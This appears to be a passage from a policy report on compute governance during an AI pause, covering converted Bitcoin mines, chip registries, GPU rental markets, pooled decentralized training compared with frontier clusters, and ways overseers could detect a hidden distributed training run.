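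6,750 × (253,000 / 262) ≈ 6.5 million H100-equivalents

That is about 26 times the size of Denton, and it is an upper limit on what the 101 sites could power with chips like Denton's. The mines do not contain these chips, and equipping them all at Denton's cost per megawatt would take more than $250 billion. Some sites are probably also too remote for AI tenants or have only intermittent electricity.

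The figure could be too low for other reasons. The EIA had no power data for 36 of the sites it found and may have missed others. Miners have also built new sites since January 2024, and newer AI chips do more computing per watt.

The mines in the EIA's count would have used about 70 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at 80% of their maximum power. For comparison, the EIA used the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's figures for the whole Bitcoin network to calculate that American Bitcoin mining used between 25 and 91 terawatt-hours in 2023. The first estimate falls within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

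### What a registry would see

A registry of large clusters would probably include most converted mines. Denton appears in securities filings, building permits, earnings calls and satellite images, and Epoch AI worked out its construction schedule without special access. Core Scientific raised nearly $4.3 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, and lenders of that much money want to know what it is funding. Contracts specify the tenant and the amount of power. If a government ordered a pause, its officials would know whom to contact and where to cut the electricity.

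Whether each site has to register still depends on the threshold. Denton is well above the 2023 American rule's threshold of about 100,000 H100s. The average mine in the EIA's count could draw up to about 102 megawatts, enough to run around 65,000 H100-equivalents after conversion. Counted on its own, such a mine would fall below the American threshold but be thousands of times over the limit of 16 in MIRI's draft treaty.

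CoreWeave's first contract with Core Scientific, in 2024, was for only 16 megawatts in Austin, or roughly 15,000 H100-equivalents at Denton's ratio. A registry that counted each site separately could miss a site that small. If the registry added up each company's sites, the rules would need to specify which company to count at each site. At Denton, one company owns the building, another owns the chips, and a third probably uses them. The owner of the chips seems the most sensible choice because chips can move to another building, but the owner of the building can most easily switch them off.

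### Telling a mine from an AI data center

A registry also has to deal with sites whose owners claim they are still mining. An inspector inside the site could immediately tell mining machines from racks of AI chips, because they look completely different. Electricity meter readings are less useful for telling them apart from outside.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how overseers might find AI chips outside a registry. It notes that most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than at night, while data centers and cryptocurrency mines use a large, steady amount around the clock. So do smelters, paper mills and some other factories. An electricity company would see a steady load of 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but could not tell from the load's size alone what the power was for.

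Overseers could mistake AI training for mining and leave it running during a pause. They could also mistake mining for AI, and waste an inspection or shut down a business that has nothing to do with AI. The second mistake would be especially likely if officials defined industrial-scale computing by its electricity use, because every large Bitcoin mine would meet that definition.

Changes in a site's electricity use provide some evidence of whether it is mining Bitcoin or running AI. Miners often shut down when power prices rise, and some are paid to do so, while an AI tenant would rarely want to. A supposed mine that kept running through every price spike would deserve a closer look. But this is weak evidence on its own, because a miner with a fixed-price contract might also have little reason to stop.

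An inspector can also check mining income. A mine running 100 megawatts of Antminer S21s should have earned about 2.6 bitcoins a day in late 2025, and the operator should have records of the payments. If the income is much too low for the electricity used, the operator would need to explain the gap, though old, inefficient machines could be an innocent reason. Correct records would show that the operator had mined, but would not prove that the mining took place at that site.

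These checks work best when most of a site has changed over to AI. Many sites will combine mining and AI for a time. Core Scientific, for example, kept mining at some sites while it converted them. A small number of AI chips would be impossible to spot in a large mine's electricity data. The 16 H100s allowed by MIRI's draft use about as much power as five mining machines, and the EIA found that individual mines can have 10,000 to 20,000 machines. Even a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, far above MIRI's limit, would use about 1% of the power at a 100-megawatt mine. Under a strict registry, officials would therefore need to inspect mines or track the chips.

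China's experience with cryptocurrency mining suggests that a ban on energy-intensive computing would not quickly shut down every site with a large electricity supply. The government banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021 and cracked down on mining, and many miners left for the United States and elsewhere. But China still had 21% of major Bitcoin mining activity that December, according to Cambridge center figures cited by the Congressional Research Service, and some miners reportedly carried on illegally. Illegal mining is easier to keep going than illegal AI training would be, because mining machines are easy to move and need little cooling equipment or bandwidth.

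The United States does not have a complete list of its mines either. In early 2024 the EIA planned a mandatory monthly survey of miners' electricity use, but dropped it after Riot and an industry group sued. By April 2026, members of Congress had introduced two bills, the Clean Cloud Act and the Data Center Transparency Act, that would have the government collect data on both mines and data centers. A list covering both would help officials notice when a listed site switched from one use to the other.

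## Idle data center chips and GPU rental markets

Many smaller installations fall between converted mines and home computers, such as university clusters, companies' own servers, small cloud providers and older machines that still work. Many contain the kind of hardware that the largest pools have used. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, for example, both needed servers with eight data center chips. Epoch AI has suggested that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips could be idle for long periods and therefore available to pools, but gave no measurement.

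### Who owns the chips

Nobody keeps a complete list of AI chips and their owners. The best public estimate is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which covers chips built for AI and leaves out gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten cited it in July 2026 as tracing 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as one group, and 3.36 million to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten call these figures chips, but they match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips would differ.

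By coincidence, Epoch AI's estimate of the world stock in December 2025 was also 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The later total of 20.2 million covers more manufacturers and probably one more quarter of sales.

"Traced" overstates the method's precision, because Epoch AI did not follow individual chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending figures. It puts whatever the named buyers do not account for in a category called "Other". In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from this category. The error had inflated "Other" by about 1 million H100-equivalents, equal to nearly a third of the 3.36 million that Koopmanschap and Barten report.

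Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Those were the latest ownership figures available in late November 2026, but capacity has grown quickly since December 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* says that shipments of Google's own chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal to a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025.

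### Untraced chips are mostly not hidden

A chip in the "Other" category may have a publicly known owner. Epoch AI thinks the most important group in the category is probably small cloud companies that specialize in AI, the largest being CoreWeave. CoreWeave files accounts with American regulators, and Epoch AI has mapped its Denton site from satellite images. CoreWeave probably owned more computing power at the end of 2025 than xAI, whose two Memphis data centers held about 550,000 H100-equivalents. If so, CoreWeave alone would make up at least a sixth of the untraced total. Other owners include national laboratories, companies that run their own AI models, and projects backed by governments outside the United States.

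Deliberately hidden chips are a much smaller group, as far as anyone can tell. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, the $3 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips, or 0.5% of the world total. The gap may have other causes, and smugglers also use other routes. These chips are hidden mainly from American export officials, and the Chinese government may know where they are.

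Knowing who owns AI chips is not enough to locate them. Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's ownership data do not show which buildings they were in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had found the facilities for only 15% of the world's AI chips. It had looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with the power to demand records should do much better. By July 2026, Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 sites with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, according to Liang (2026). Some were still under construction.

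Customs records can narrow the search to a country. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026 (reported in 何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Most of the chips a registry would need to list are therefore in the United States, but customs records cannot show how many are in small server rooms.

### What "idle" can mean

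Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to run other companies' models or to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on social media.

Many idle chips had been sold but were not yet running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were operating. It based this estimate on an assumed delay of three to six months between sale and use, not on a count of operating chips. The assumption rested partly on CoreWeave's statement that installation took about three months, which CoreWeave later said it had cut to weeks. A chip in a warehouse or a building without power cannot train anything, but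 its owner could install it elsewhere, and a registry that listed only working data centers would not include it.

Cloud companies also have idle machines, which they often rent out cheaply on the condition that they can take them back at short notice. This kind of idle capacity is the most useful to a pool, and SWARM's four-week run relied on it.

Several signs suggest that cloud companies had few unsold chip hours in 2026. The hourly price of renting a data center chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Nvidia had already said its cloud chips were sold out in the quarter ending October 2025, according to CIO Dive, though Nvidia benefits from that impression. None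 of this measures unsold hours directly, and small clouds may have more of them than large ones.

A chip can also be underused while someone is renting it. Microsoft researchers studied one of the company's training clusters in 2017 and found that chips assigned to a job were busy only about half the time. Even a busy chip rarely reaches its rated speed, whether it is training a model or running a finished one. When Epoch AI tested Nvidia's GB300 chips with Kimi K3, a large open model, the chips delivered about half the output Epoch AI had calculated, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

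A pool can use very little of this lost time. Many of the gaps last a fraction of a second, and the customer's model still fills the chip's memory during them. Longer gaps, such as nights when fewer people use a chatbot, are more useful, but the chips' owner can best fill them with its own training.

Retired chips are easier for outsiders to get, but they add little computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, and its Nvidia figures begin only in 2022. These gaps have a limited effect because newer chips make up most of the total. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, world capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. After three years of growth at that rate, the original chips would provide less than 6% of the total. Old chips are also expensive to run. Eight of Nvidia's V100s, from 2017, have about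 the same rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic as one H100 but draw more than three times as much power.

### How rental marketplaces work

An organizer who wants spare machines does not have to approach each owner. Online marketplaces let people rent chips by the hour from many suppliers. Three of them show the range:

| | Who supplies the machines | How renters know what they are getting | How the price is set | Typical connection |
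|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Anyone from a hobbyist to a data center | Automatic speed and reliability tests | Owners name a price, or renters bid for time that they may lose | Varies, with measured speeds in each listing |
| Salad | Mostly people with gaming computers | The company's app tests each computer | The company sets rates for each type of card | Home broadband |
| Akash | Mostly small clouds and data centers | Auditors can vouch for a supplier | Suppliers bid for each job | Mostly data center links |

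Of the GPU rental markets, Salad is the closest to volunteer computing. Owners leave its app running when they are not using their computers and earn credit to spend on things like games and gift cards. Jobs have to tolerate being interrupted when an owner wants the computer back. Akash records its deals on a blockchain, but the machines it rents out are mostly ordinary commercial servers.

In 2025, an RTX 4090 typically rented for about 30 to 50 cents an hour on rental marketplaces, and an H100 for about $2 to $3. It takes six of these gaming cards to match the H100's rated speed, and renting six would cost $1.80 to $3 an hour. The same amount of computing therefore costs about the same on either chip, so a pool that could get H100s would have little reason to choose gaming cards.

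The total cost of a large run is modest for a company. Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP would take about 330,000 GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. At 2025 prices, that would cost $700,000 to $1 million, before any extra cost from slow connections or rejected work.

Renting also complicates a chip registry, because one customer might combine servers from dozens of owners who each have too few chips to register. Officials who totaled chips by owner would find no one over the limit. To detect the combined use, they would also need the marketplaces' customer records.

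### io.net's 1.8 million fake GPUs

Some marketplaces advertise very large numbers of chips. One of them, io.net, combines hardware from data centers, cryptocurrency miners and individuals, and planned to reward suppliers with its own cryptocurrency. According to company notes titled *Token and Reward Related News*, suppliers in its 2024 trial could earn rewards for keeping a machine available even if nobody rented it. This gave people a reason to list machines that did not exist.

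In April 2024, io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to join its network. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes him describing several days of "cat and mouse" as his team tried to separate them from the real ones. According to the company notes, io.net used demanding test jobs to catch fake machines after an earlier incident. A computer without an H100 can easily report having one, but it cannot finish such a job as fast as an H100 would.

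The number of active GPUs on the network then fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), though another account puts the low point at 100,000. The drop included real GPUs whose suppliers had not restarted and updated their machines after the company changed its security software. Critics had already questioned whether io.net had as many GPUs as it advertised. The figure of 1.8 million comes from Shadid, who had an interest in presenting the problem as an attack. No independent audit seems to have established how many of the 600,000 were real.

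Genuine listings can overstate capacity too. A machine may be offline, already rented, or listed on several marketplaces at once. The remaining machines may have too little memory or too slow a connection. A marketplace's advertised total, like a volunteer project's count of registered users, is therefore poor evidence of how large a training run its machines could support.

### Large-memory servers and single cards

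For pooled pretraining, one server with eight H100s is far more useful than 27 homes with an RTX 4090 each, although both have about the same amount of memory. Data center chips outside the largest companies, the "Other" category, total 3.36 million H100-equivalents, roughly four to ten times the estimate for all gaming cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Most data center chips sold since 2022 have more than 24 gigabytes, and many are in servers that could hold a replica of a model with tens of billions of parameters. However, CoreWeave and others keep many of these chips in very large sites that even a loose registry would list. Nobody has published a breakdown by size of site, so the amount in small server rooms is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find sites reliably only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so many smaller sites could go undetected.

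Single gaming cards are easy to find on GPU rental marketplaces, while full servers come from fewer, more professional suppliers. In 2024, io.net planned to increase its stock of H100s and A100s by finding two or three suppliers of each in every region rather than recruiting individuals.

At its largest, Covenant-72B used only about 370 H100-equivalents, or roughly one nine-thousandth of the "Other" category. A pool many times larger would still need only a small part of the hardware outside the biggest companies, but it would have to outbid the owners' other customers. In a pause, those customers would probably include businesses that had lost access to the large data centers but still wanted to run AI models, which would push prices up further.

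## How much a pool could train beside a frontier cluster

A count of chips does not show how much training a pool could do. Some machines would be off at any given moment, and the rest would run well below their rated speed. Training many replicas at once also makes each operation less useful. One formula covers all of this:

effective compute = machines × peak speed × utilization × availability × time / loss from division

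Utilization is the share of its rated speed that a machine reaches while training. Availability is the share of time it spends training. The loss from division is how many times more compute the pool uses than a central cluster would need to train an equally good model.

### A million home cards

Suppose the owners of one million RTX 4090 gaming cards lend them to a pool for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each card has a peak speed of 165 trillion FLOP/s, reaches 30% of it and runs half the time:

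1,000,000 × 165 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the pool trains 10,000 replicas, Epoch AI estimates that dividing the work reduces effective compute by a factor of about 6, which leaves 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 1.8 times the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI considers typical of GPT-4, Llama 3 and other leading models of their generation. Before that reduction, the pool's total compute is more than 200 times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit a training run.

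The number of cards is the most doubtful assumption. One million cards would be between a sixth and two-fifths of all home cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, during a global emergency. With 280,000 cards and everything else unchanged, the effective compute falls to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The example also leaves out the time cards would lose waiting for one another if each replica were spread across many homes. In Pluralis-8B, contributors' machines ran at only about 20% of their rated speed. At that rate, a million cards would provide 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. Their replicas would also need far more machines than those in Pluralis-8B did.

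Such a pool would be an expensive way to train a model. Each card would run for 1,200 hours, so electricity alone would cost about $120 per card at average American prices, or $120 million for the whole pool. A company could rent enough H100s to train an equally good model for $50 million to $75 million at 2025 prices. The pool would make financial sense only if the owners ignored the cost of electricity or the company could not get the H100s.

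### How the loss grows with the number of replicas

The loss of 6 is an extrapolation. From the measurements by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that eight replicas need 1.5 times as much compute as one. It gives 6 as a "naive" figure for 10,000 replicas without showing the calculation, but assuming the same percentage increase for every doubling reproduces it. Eight replicas are three doublings from one, so each doubling multiplies the loss by about 1.145. Going from one to 10,000 takes about 13.3 doublings:

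1.145^13.3 ≈ 6

Nobody has tested this estimate. Charles and colleagues trained with at most eight replicas, so it extrapolates more than a thousand times beyond their data. Their own formula for loss implies a factor of about 9 at 10,000 replicas, which would cut the effective compute in the example to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

They also tried three other kinds of formula. The one that best predicted the results for a model they had held back bases the penalty on the number of replicas rather than the number of doublings. At thousands of replicas, it would predict that larger models do worse than smaller ones, which is hard to believe. All the formulas fit the results for up to eight replicas reasonably well, so those results aren't enough to determine what happens at 10,000. The true loss could also be lower than 6, because the measured penalty shrank as models grew.

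Another difficulty is that, as Charles and colleagues found, the best total amount of text per step grows much more slowly than the number of replicas. By their formula, 10,000 replicas should together process only about 23 times as much text per step as one replica training alone, so each would get about 1/440 as much. Each replica would then finish its steps sooner and have to exchange updates more often. Giving every replica more text would avoid this, but the model would learn less from each token.

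Organizers could reduce the loss by using fewer replicas, each spread over more cards. The next table shows this for the same million cards, with half running at any time. It uses Epoch AI's rate of loss and the usual 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and ignores the memory needed for intermediate results.

| Replicas | Running cards per replica | Largest model that fits | Loss from division | Effective compute |
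|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 7.5 trillion parameters | 2.5 | 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 500 | 750 billion parameters | 3.8 | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 50 | 75 billion parameters | 6.0 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

With 10,000 replicas, the model would be too small for the available compute. Training a 75-billion-parameter model with 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 475 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details are public, on just over 30 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. A pool with 1,000 replicas could train a 750-billion-parameter model on a more sensible 48 trillion tokens. But each replica would then depend on about 500 home connections, and the cards would probably spend more time waiting. The effective compute figures in the table's first two rows are therefore too high,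 because they assume the same 30% utilization throughout.

### Beside the largest data centers

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the training speed of a frontier site, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, assuming 30% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic.

Frontier sites have grown quickly since. Epoch AI's database of data centers, in a version from the end of November 2026, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Its owner is SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. *Largest AI Data Center* explains that these figures count an H100 as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At the same 30% utilization, the site's training speed is:

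1,475,000 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s

The following table compares this with several pools, assuming each could train for 100 days without a break. The speeds do not account for any slowdown from dividing the training among machines.

| | Speed (FLOP/s) | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Times slower than Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, average over the run | 9 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^22 | 98,000 |
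| Covenant-72B, average from the run's records | 7 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^23 | 13,000 |
| Templar, the same network, by Epoch AI's estimate | 9 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^24 | 970 |
| Folding@home's peak in 2020 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 | 360 |
| One million home cards | 2.5 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 35 |
| Frontier site in late 2025 | 3 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 3 |
| Colossus 2 in November 2026 | 8.8 × 10^20 | 7.6 × 10^27 | 1 |

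After accounting for the efficiency lost by dividing the work among them, the million cards would be about 210 times slower than Colossus 2. Grok 4's training run is still the largest whose size is publicly known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 could do that much computing in about a week, while the million cards would need nearly four years to do the same amount of effective compute.

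Folding@home's figure is generous because it is based on the project's own count and is not reduced for utilization. At 30% utilization, the lowest earlier estimate of the project's speed would give only about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

The table also mixes levels of precision. The frontier figures are for 8-bit arithmetic and the home-card figure is for 16-bit, so comparing both at 16 bits would roughly halve the gap. The home cards can also use 8-bit arithmetic, and comparing both at 8 bits would give most of the same reduction.

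Epoch AI's data center figures are estimates. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That ranking, from early November, listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, compared with 1,246 in the newer database. Companies also divide large sites among several jobs, so few training runs use a whole site. These uncertainties are too small to change the comparison much.

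The largest sites are also growing faster than they used to. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the speed of leading AI clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to early 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, a pool would have to more than triple in size each year to keep the same ratio to the largest site.

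### Epoch AI's estimate of when pools could catch up

Pools had been growing much faster than that. Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest decentralized runs had increased 600,000 times since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Compute for frontier models was growing about 5 times a year, so pools were closing the gap by a factor of 4 each year:

years to catch up = log(gap) / log(20 / 5)

Epoch AI puts the gap for the largest runs at 1,000-fold, which pools would take five years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Even if both trends continued, pools would not catch up until 2030 or 2031.

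Growing 20-fold in a year is much easier for a small pool than for a large one. Covenant-72B averaged 17 peers, so growing 20-fold would require about 340, and doing it again would require nearly 7,000. Epoch AI looked at three kinds of existing computing resources to judge how far such growth could go.

Idle AI chips could in theory provide the most compute, but Epoch AI thinks that pools could access only a fraction of them and that this fraction is hard to estimate.

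An estimate based on Folding@home is much lower. A training pool that matched the project's 2020 peak could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them. The mining company IREN put the cost of adding 10^18 hashes per second at $30 million, including buildings and machines. Epoch AI scaled this up to the whole network, which is about 943 times as fast, and got roughly $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This compares only spending, and a pool would also need a way to pay for the hardware. Bitcoin's new coins, which go to miners, were worth nearly $12 billion a year at the March 2026 price.

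From Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI concluded that networks such as Prime Intellect's could grow 30 to 3,000 times. Longer runs would raise the increase in training compute to between 50 and 5,000 times. (These ranges imply a starting speed of about 10^17 FLOP/s. That is close to the figure from Covenant-72B's records and far below Epoch AI's own figure for Templar.)

Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six years of growth at the current rate. But a pool growing 20-fold a year would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. Three to six years matches fourfold annual growth, the rate at which pools were gaining on the frontier, so Epoch AI may have used the wrong rate. If so, its conclusion that pools will not catch up this decade is better supported than it claimed. A pool that started 1,000 times behind and grew 5,000-fold in 2.8 years would still be about 20 times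 behind, because the frontier would have grown nearly 100-fold by then. The pool would then have no room left to keep growing at that pace.

Epoch AI still expects pools "to not trail that far behind the frontier", because better chips and algorithms will let them do more with the same resources.

### The case for faster growth

Alexander Long, who founded Pluralis, made the most detailed case for large pools in 2024. He argued that a pool could become bigger than any company's cluster, and that its cost per operation would matter less than the quality of the model it produced. Users tend to switch to the best model, so the extra revenue from that model could pay for inefficient training. Pools could also finance their growth by training useful smaller models first.

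Long conceded that volunteering was not enough. He noted that Folding@home's peak computing speed was about a hundredth that of the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. His main evidence was that Bitcoin miners used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as Meta's H100s would need. He compared power because mining does not use floating-point operations.

The comparison with Bitcoin has become weaker since 2024. Bitcoin's 2022 average power draw is now only about 14 times that of the largest AI site, Colossus 2, which draws 1.2 gigawatts. The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database have a combined computing capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, close to Bitcoin's 2022 average. Bitcoin is also a doubtful example of a pool of ordinary people's machines, because much of its mining takes place at industrial sites.

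Better methods for scattered training would also help large companies. Epoch AI worked out how a company could connect 23 data centers in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometers of its own fiber. Together, the sites would use 10 gigawatts and could train a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, over a thousand times the effective compute of the million home cards. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to divide training runs between sites as it gets harder to find enough power in one place. If they do, scattered training could become common at the frontier without narrowing the gap between frontier companies and volunteer pools.

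### The runs of 2026

As of December 2026, the largest pooled training run was Covenant-72B, from March, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That was eight times INTELLECT-1's total from late 2024, or about fivefold growth a year between the two runs. Because no larger run followed, the record grew less than threefold a year over the two years since INTELLECT-1. At 20-fold growth a year, it should have reached about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026.

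This is slower than Epoch AI's trend, Long's hopes, and the growth of frontier data centers over the same period. But a record that depends on a few projects can stay flat for a year and then jump. Covenant-72B's compute would have cost $1 million or less to rent at 2025 prices, so a run 20 times larger might cost $20 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Matching Grok 4 would take about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B and cost $700 million to $1 billion.

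Pluralis's results partly support Long. Its largest run used nearly 20 times as much compute as one nine months earlier, but its next run was much smaller. The company said in 2026 that it was doing further runs with many participants.

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run so far by both parameters and amount of text, and announces that the network will next train several models in parallel. The company said it was moving "from provability to performance". Splitting its resources among several models makes sense for a company that wants useful ones, but it slows the growth of the largest run.

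The quality of the models also suggests that pools were well behind. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) thought Covenant-72B would have been pleasant to use in 2023 or 2024 but was somewhat old-fashioned by 2026. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, found many promising early results, particularly for models with a few billion parameters. It noted that projects rarely report how much computing and communication they use in total, which makes it hard to compare a pool with a central cluster.

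The most ambitious plan of the year was to train a trillion-parameter model on the Bittensor subnet that had produced Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the plan, which followed the departure of the team that built the network. BlockEden.xyz sells services to blockchain developers, so its article is weak evidence that the plan was realistic.

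At the 20 tokens per parameter that Charles and colleagues used, such a model would need about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if every parameter helped process every token, which would take 54 years at Covenant-72B's average speed. Most models of this size use only a small part of their parameters for each token. With 30 billion parameters used for each token and 15 trillion tokens of text, the run would need about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15 months at the same speed.

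## Detecting a training run spread over many places

The organizers of every pooled run described so far announced it publicly. These runs are therefore a poor guide to how easily an overseer, such as a government agency enforcing a pause, could find a secret one. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a real pool. The evidence comes mostly from policy papers, which reason from a run's need for connections, money, people and electricity.

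All of these leave traces, but so do many innocent activities. Suppose 10,000 American homes join a pool, and a test flags 90% of them along with 1% of the country's other 130 million or so households. It would flag 9,000 participants and 1.3 million other homes, so more than 99% of the alarms would be false. For home hardware, a test's false alarm rate can matter more than the share of participants it finds.

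### Network traffic

Chips in a data center exchange gradients over an internal network that outsiders cannot observe, while those in a pool exchange them over the public internet. Most internet traffic is encrypted, however, so an internet provider can see only how much data a customer sends, when, and to which addresses.

Low-communication training keeps the volume of network traffic small. Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, modeled training runs made up of many small sites in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). He estimates that each site could need less than 40 megabits per second, while the average American home connection can upload 57. He rates traffic monitoring as very weak against both private groups and states, and does not recommend it.

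His comparison probably understates how much a home would stand out, because households rarely use their connections at full speed. A steady 40 megabits per second adds up to 13 terabytes a month, while an American household typically uses less than one. Pluralis-8B, which split its model among machines, needed several times more than 40 megabits per second at busy times. But 13 terabytes a month would not stand out for a business or a rented server, and most of the machines in the largest pools were servers.

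The timing of data transfers is another possible clue. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then all exchanged data at once. But nightly backups and security cameras also produce large, regular transfers, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan do not consider timing a dependable sign. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), they suggest that cloud companies might recognize a divided run from the volume of data and the addresses its machines contact. Each company sees only its own part of the run, so the companies would have to share information about their customers.

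Providers would have to analyze whom all their customers communicate with, which would be a large loss of privacy for such weak evidence. Rahman rates the burden on people outside the pool as medium, which seems too low.

Open pools are much easier to trace. Their machines have to find one another or a shared relay, so an overseer who joins can learn some of the addresses involved. The organizers may have better records. Pluralis logged requests to join Pluralis-8B from 612 internet addresses, and every update in Covenant-72B passed through storage rented from a single company. An address identifies a connection, not a person, but the internet provider usually knows who pays for the connection. Asking providers about a few hundred addresses intrudes on far fewer people than watching everyone's traffic.

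### Payments and purchases

Payments to participants create another record. The peers that trained Covenant-72B earned tokens on Bittensor, and anyone can read the payments on its public ledger. The accounts have no names attached, but someone who sells tokens through a regulated exchange usually has to prove their identity.

A payment is good evidence that an account took part in the network but weaker evidence about hardware, because one person can hold several accounts and some participants may fake their work. Reading the ledger doesn't invade anyone's privacy, but linking an account to a name can reveal everything else its owner has bought or sold with it. Volunteers aren't paid, so they leave no payment records.

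Hardware purchases and rental bills are more useful for finding a single owner. Rahman argues that it is easy to detect a private organization in a market economy spending millions or billions of dollars on AI hardware. He compares dividing hardware among small sites to structuring, which means breaking a large payment into amounts too small for a bank to report. American banks must report a customer's cash transactions when they total more than $10,000 in a day, and structuring is illegal even if the money is legitimate. Rahman suggests that overseers could similarly audit organizations they suspect of buying computing hardware without declaring it.

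A bank can total a customer's transactions because it has checked who the customer is. Kryś and colleagues, who call dividing a run among cloud providers "compute structuring", say that work on similar identity checks for computing is too slow. GPU marketplaces would need to make these checks too, and someone would have to combine all the reports.

Such a system would also produce many false alarms. American financial institutions file more than 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year, and most never lead to a prosecution. Universities, film studios and AI start-ups buy the same kinds of servers as someone assembling an illegal training run. Sales records are nearly useless for home hardware, because a shop cannot tell whether a customer wants a $2,000 graphics card for games or for training, and most volunteers would already own a suitable card.

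Governments have other ways to follow the hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes using customs data to track important components for large computing facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest that officers pose as buyers or sellers of AI chips to get inside smuggling networks. Neither method would help much in detecting a state that uses chips it already owns.

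### Recruitment and staff

An overseer can read a public pool's recruitment appeals, software and progress reports as easily as a volunteer can. The organizers are often easy to identify because many are companies with investors. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the most prominent start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025.

Public recruitment is strong evidence that a project exists but weaker evidence of what it is doing. Folding@home recruits in much the same way, and so would a pool training a model small enough to be legal. Organizers may also exaggerate the size of their network or announce runs that never happen. Reading public posts has little effect on privacy, though compiling a list of everyone who joined would have more.

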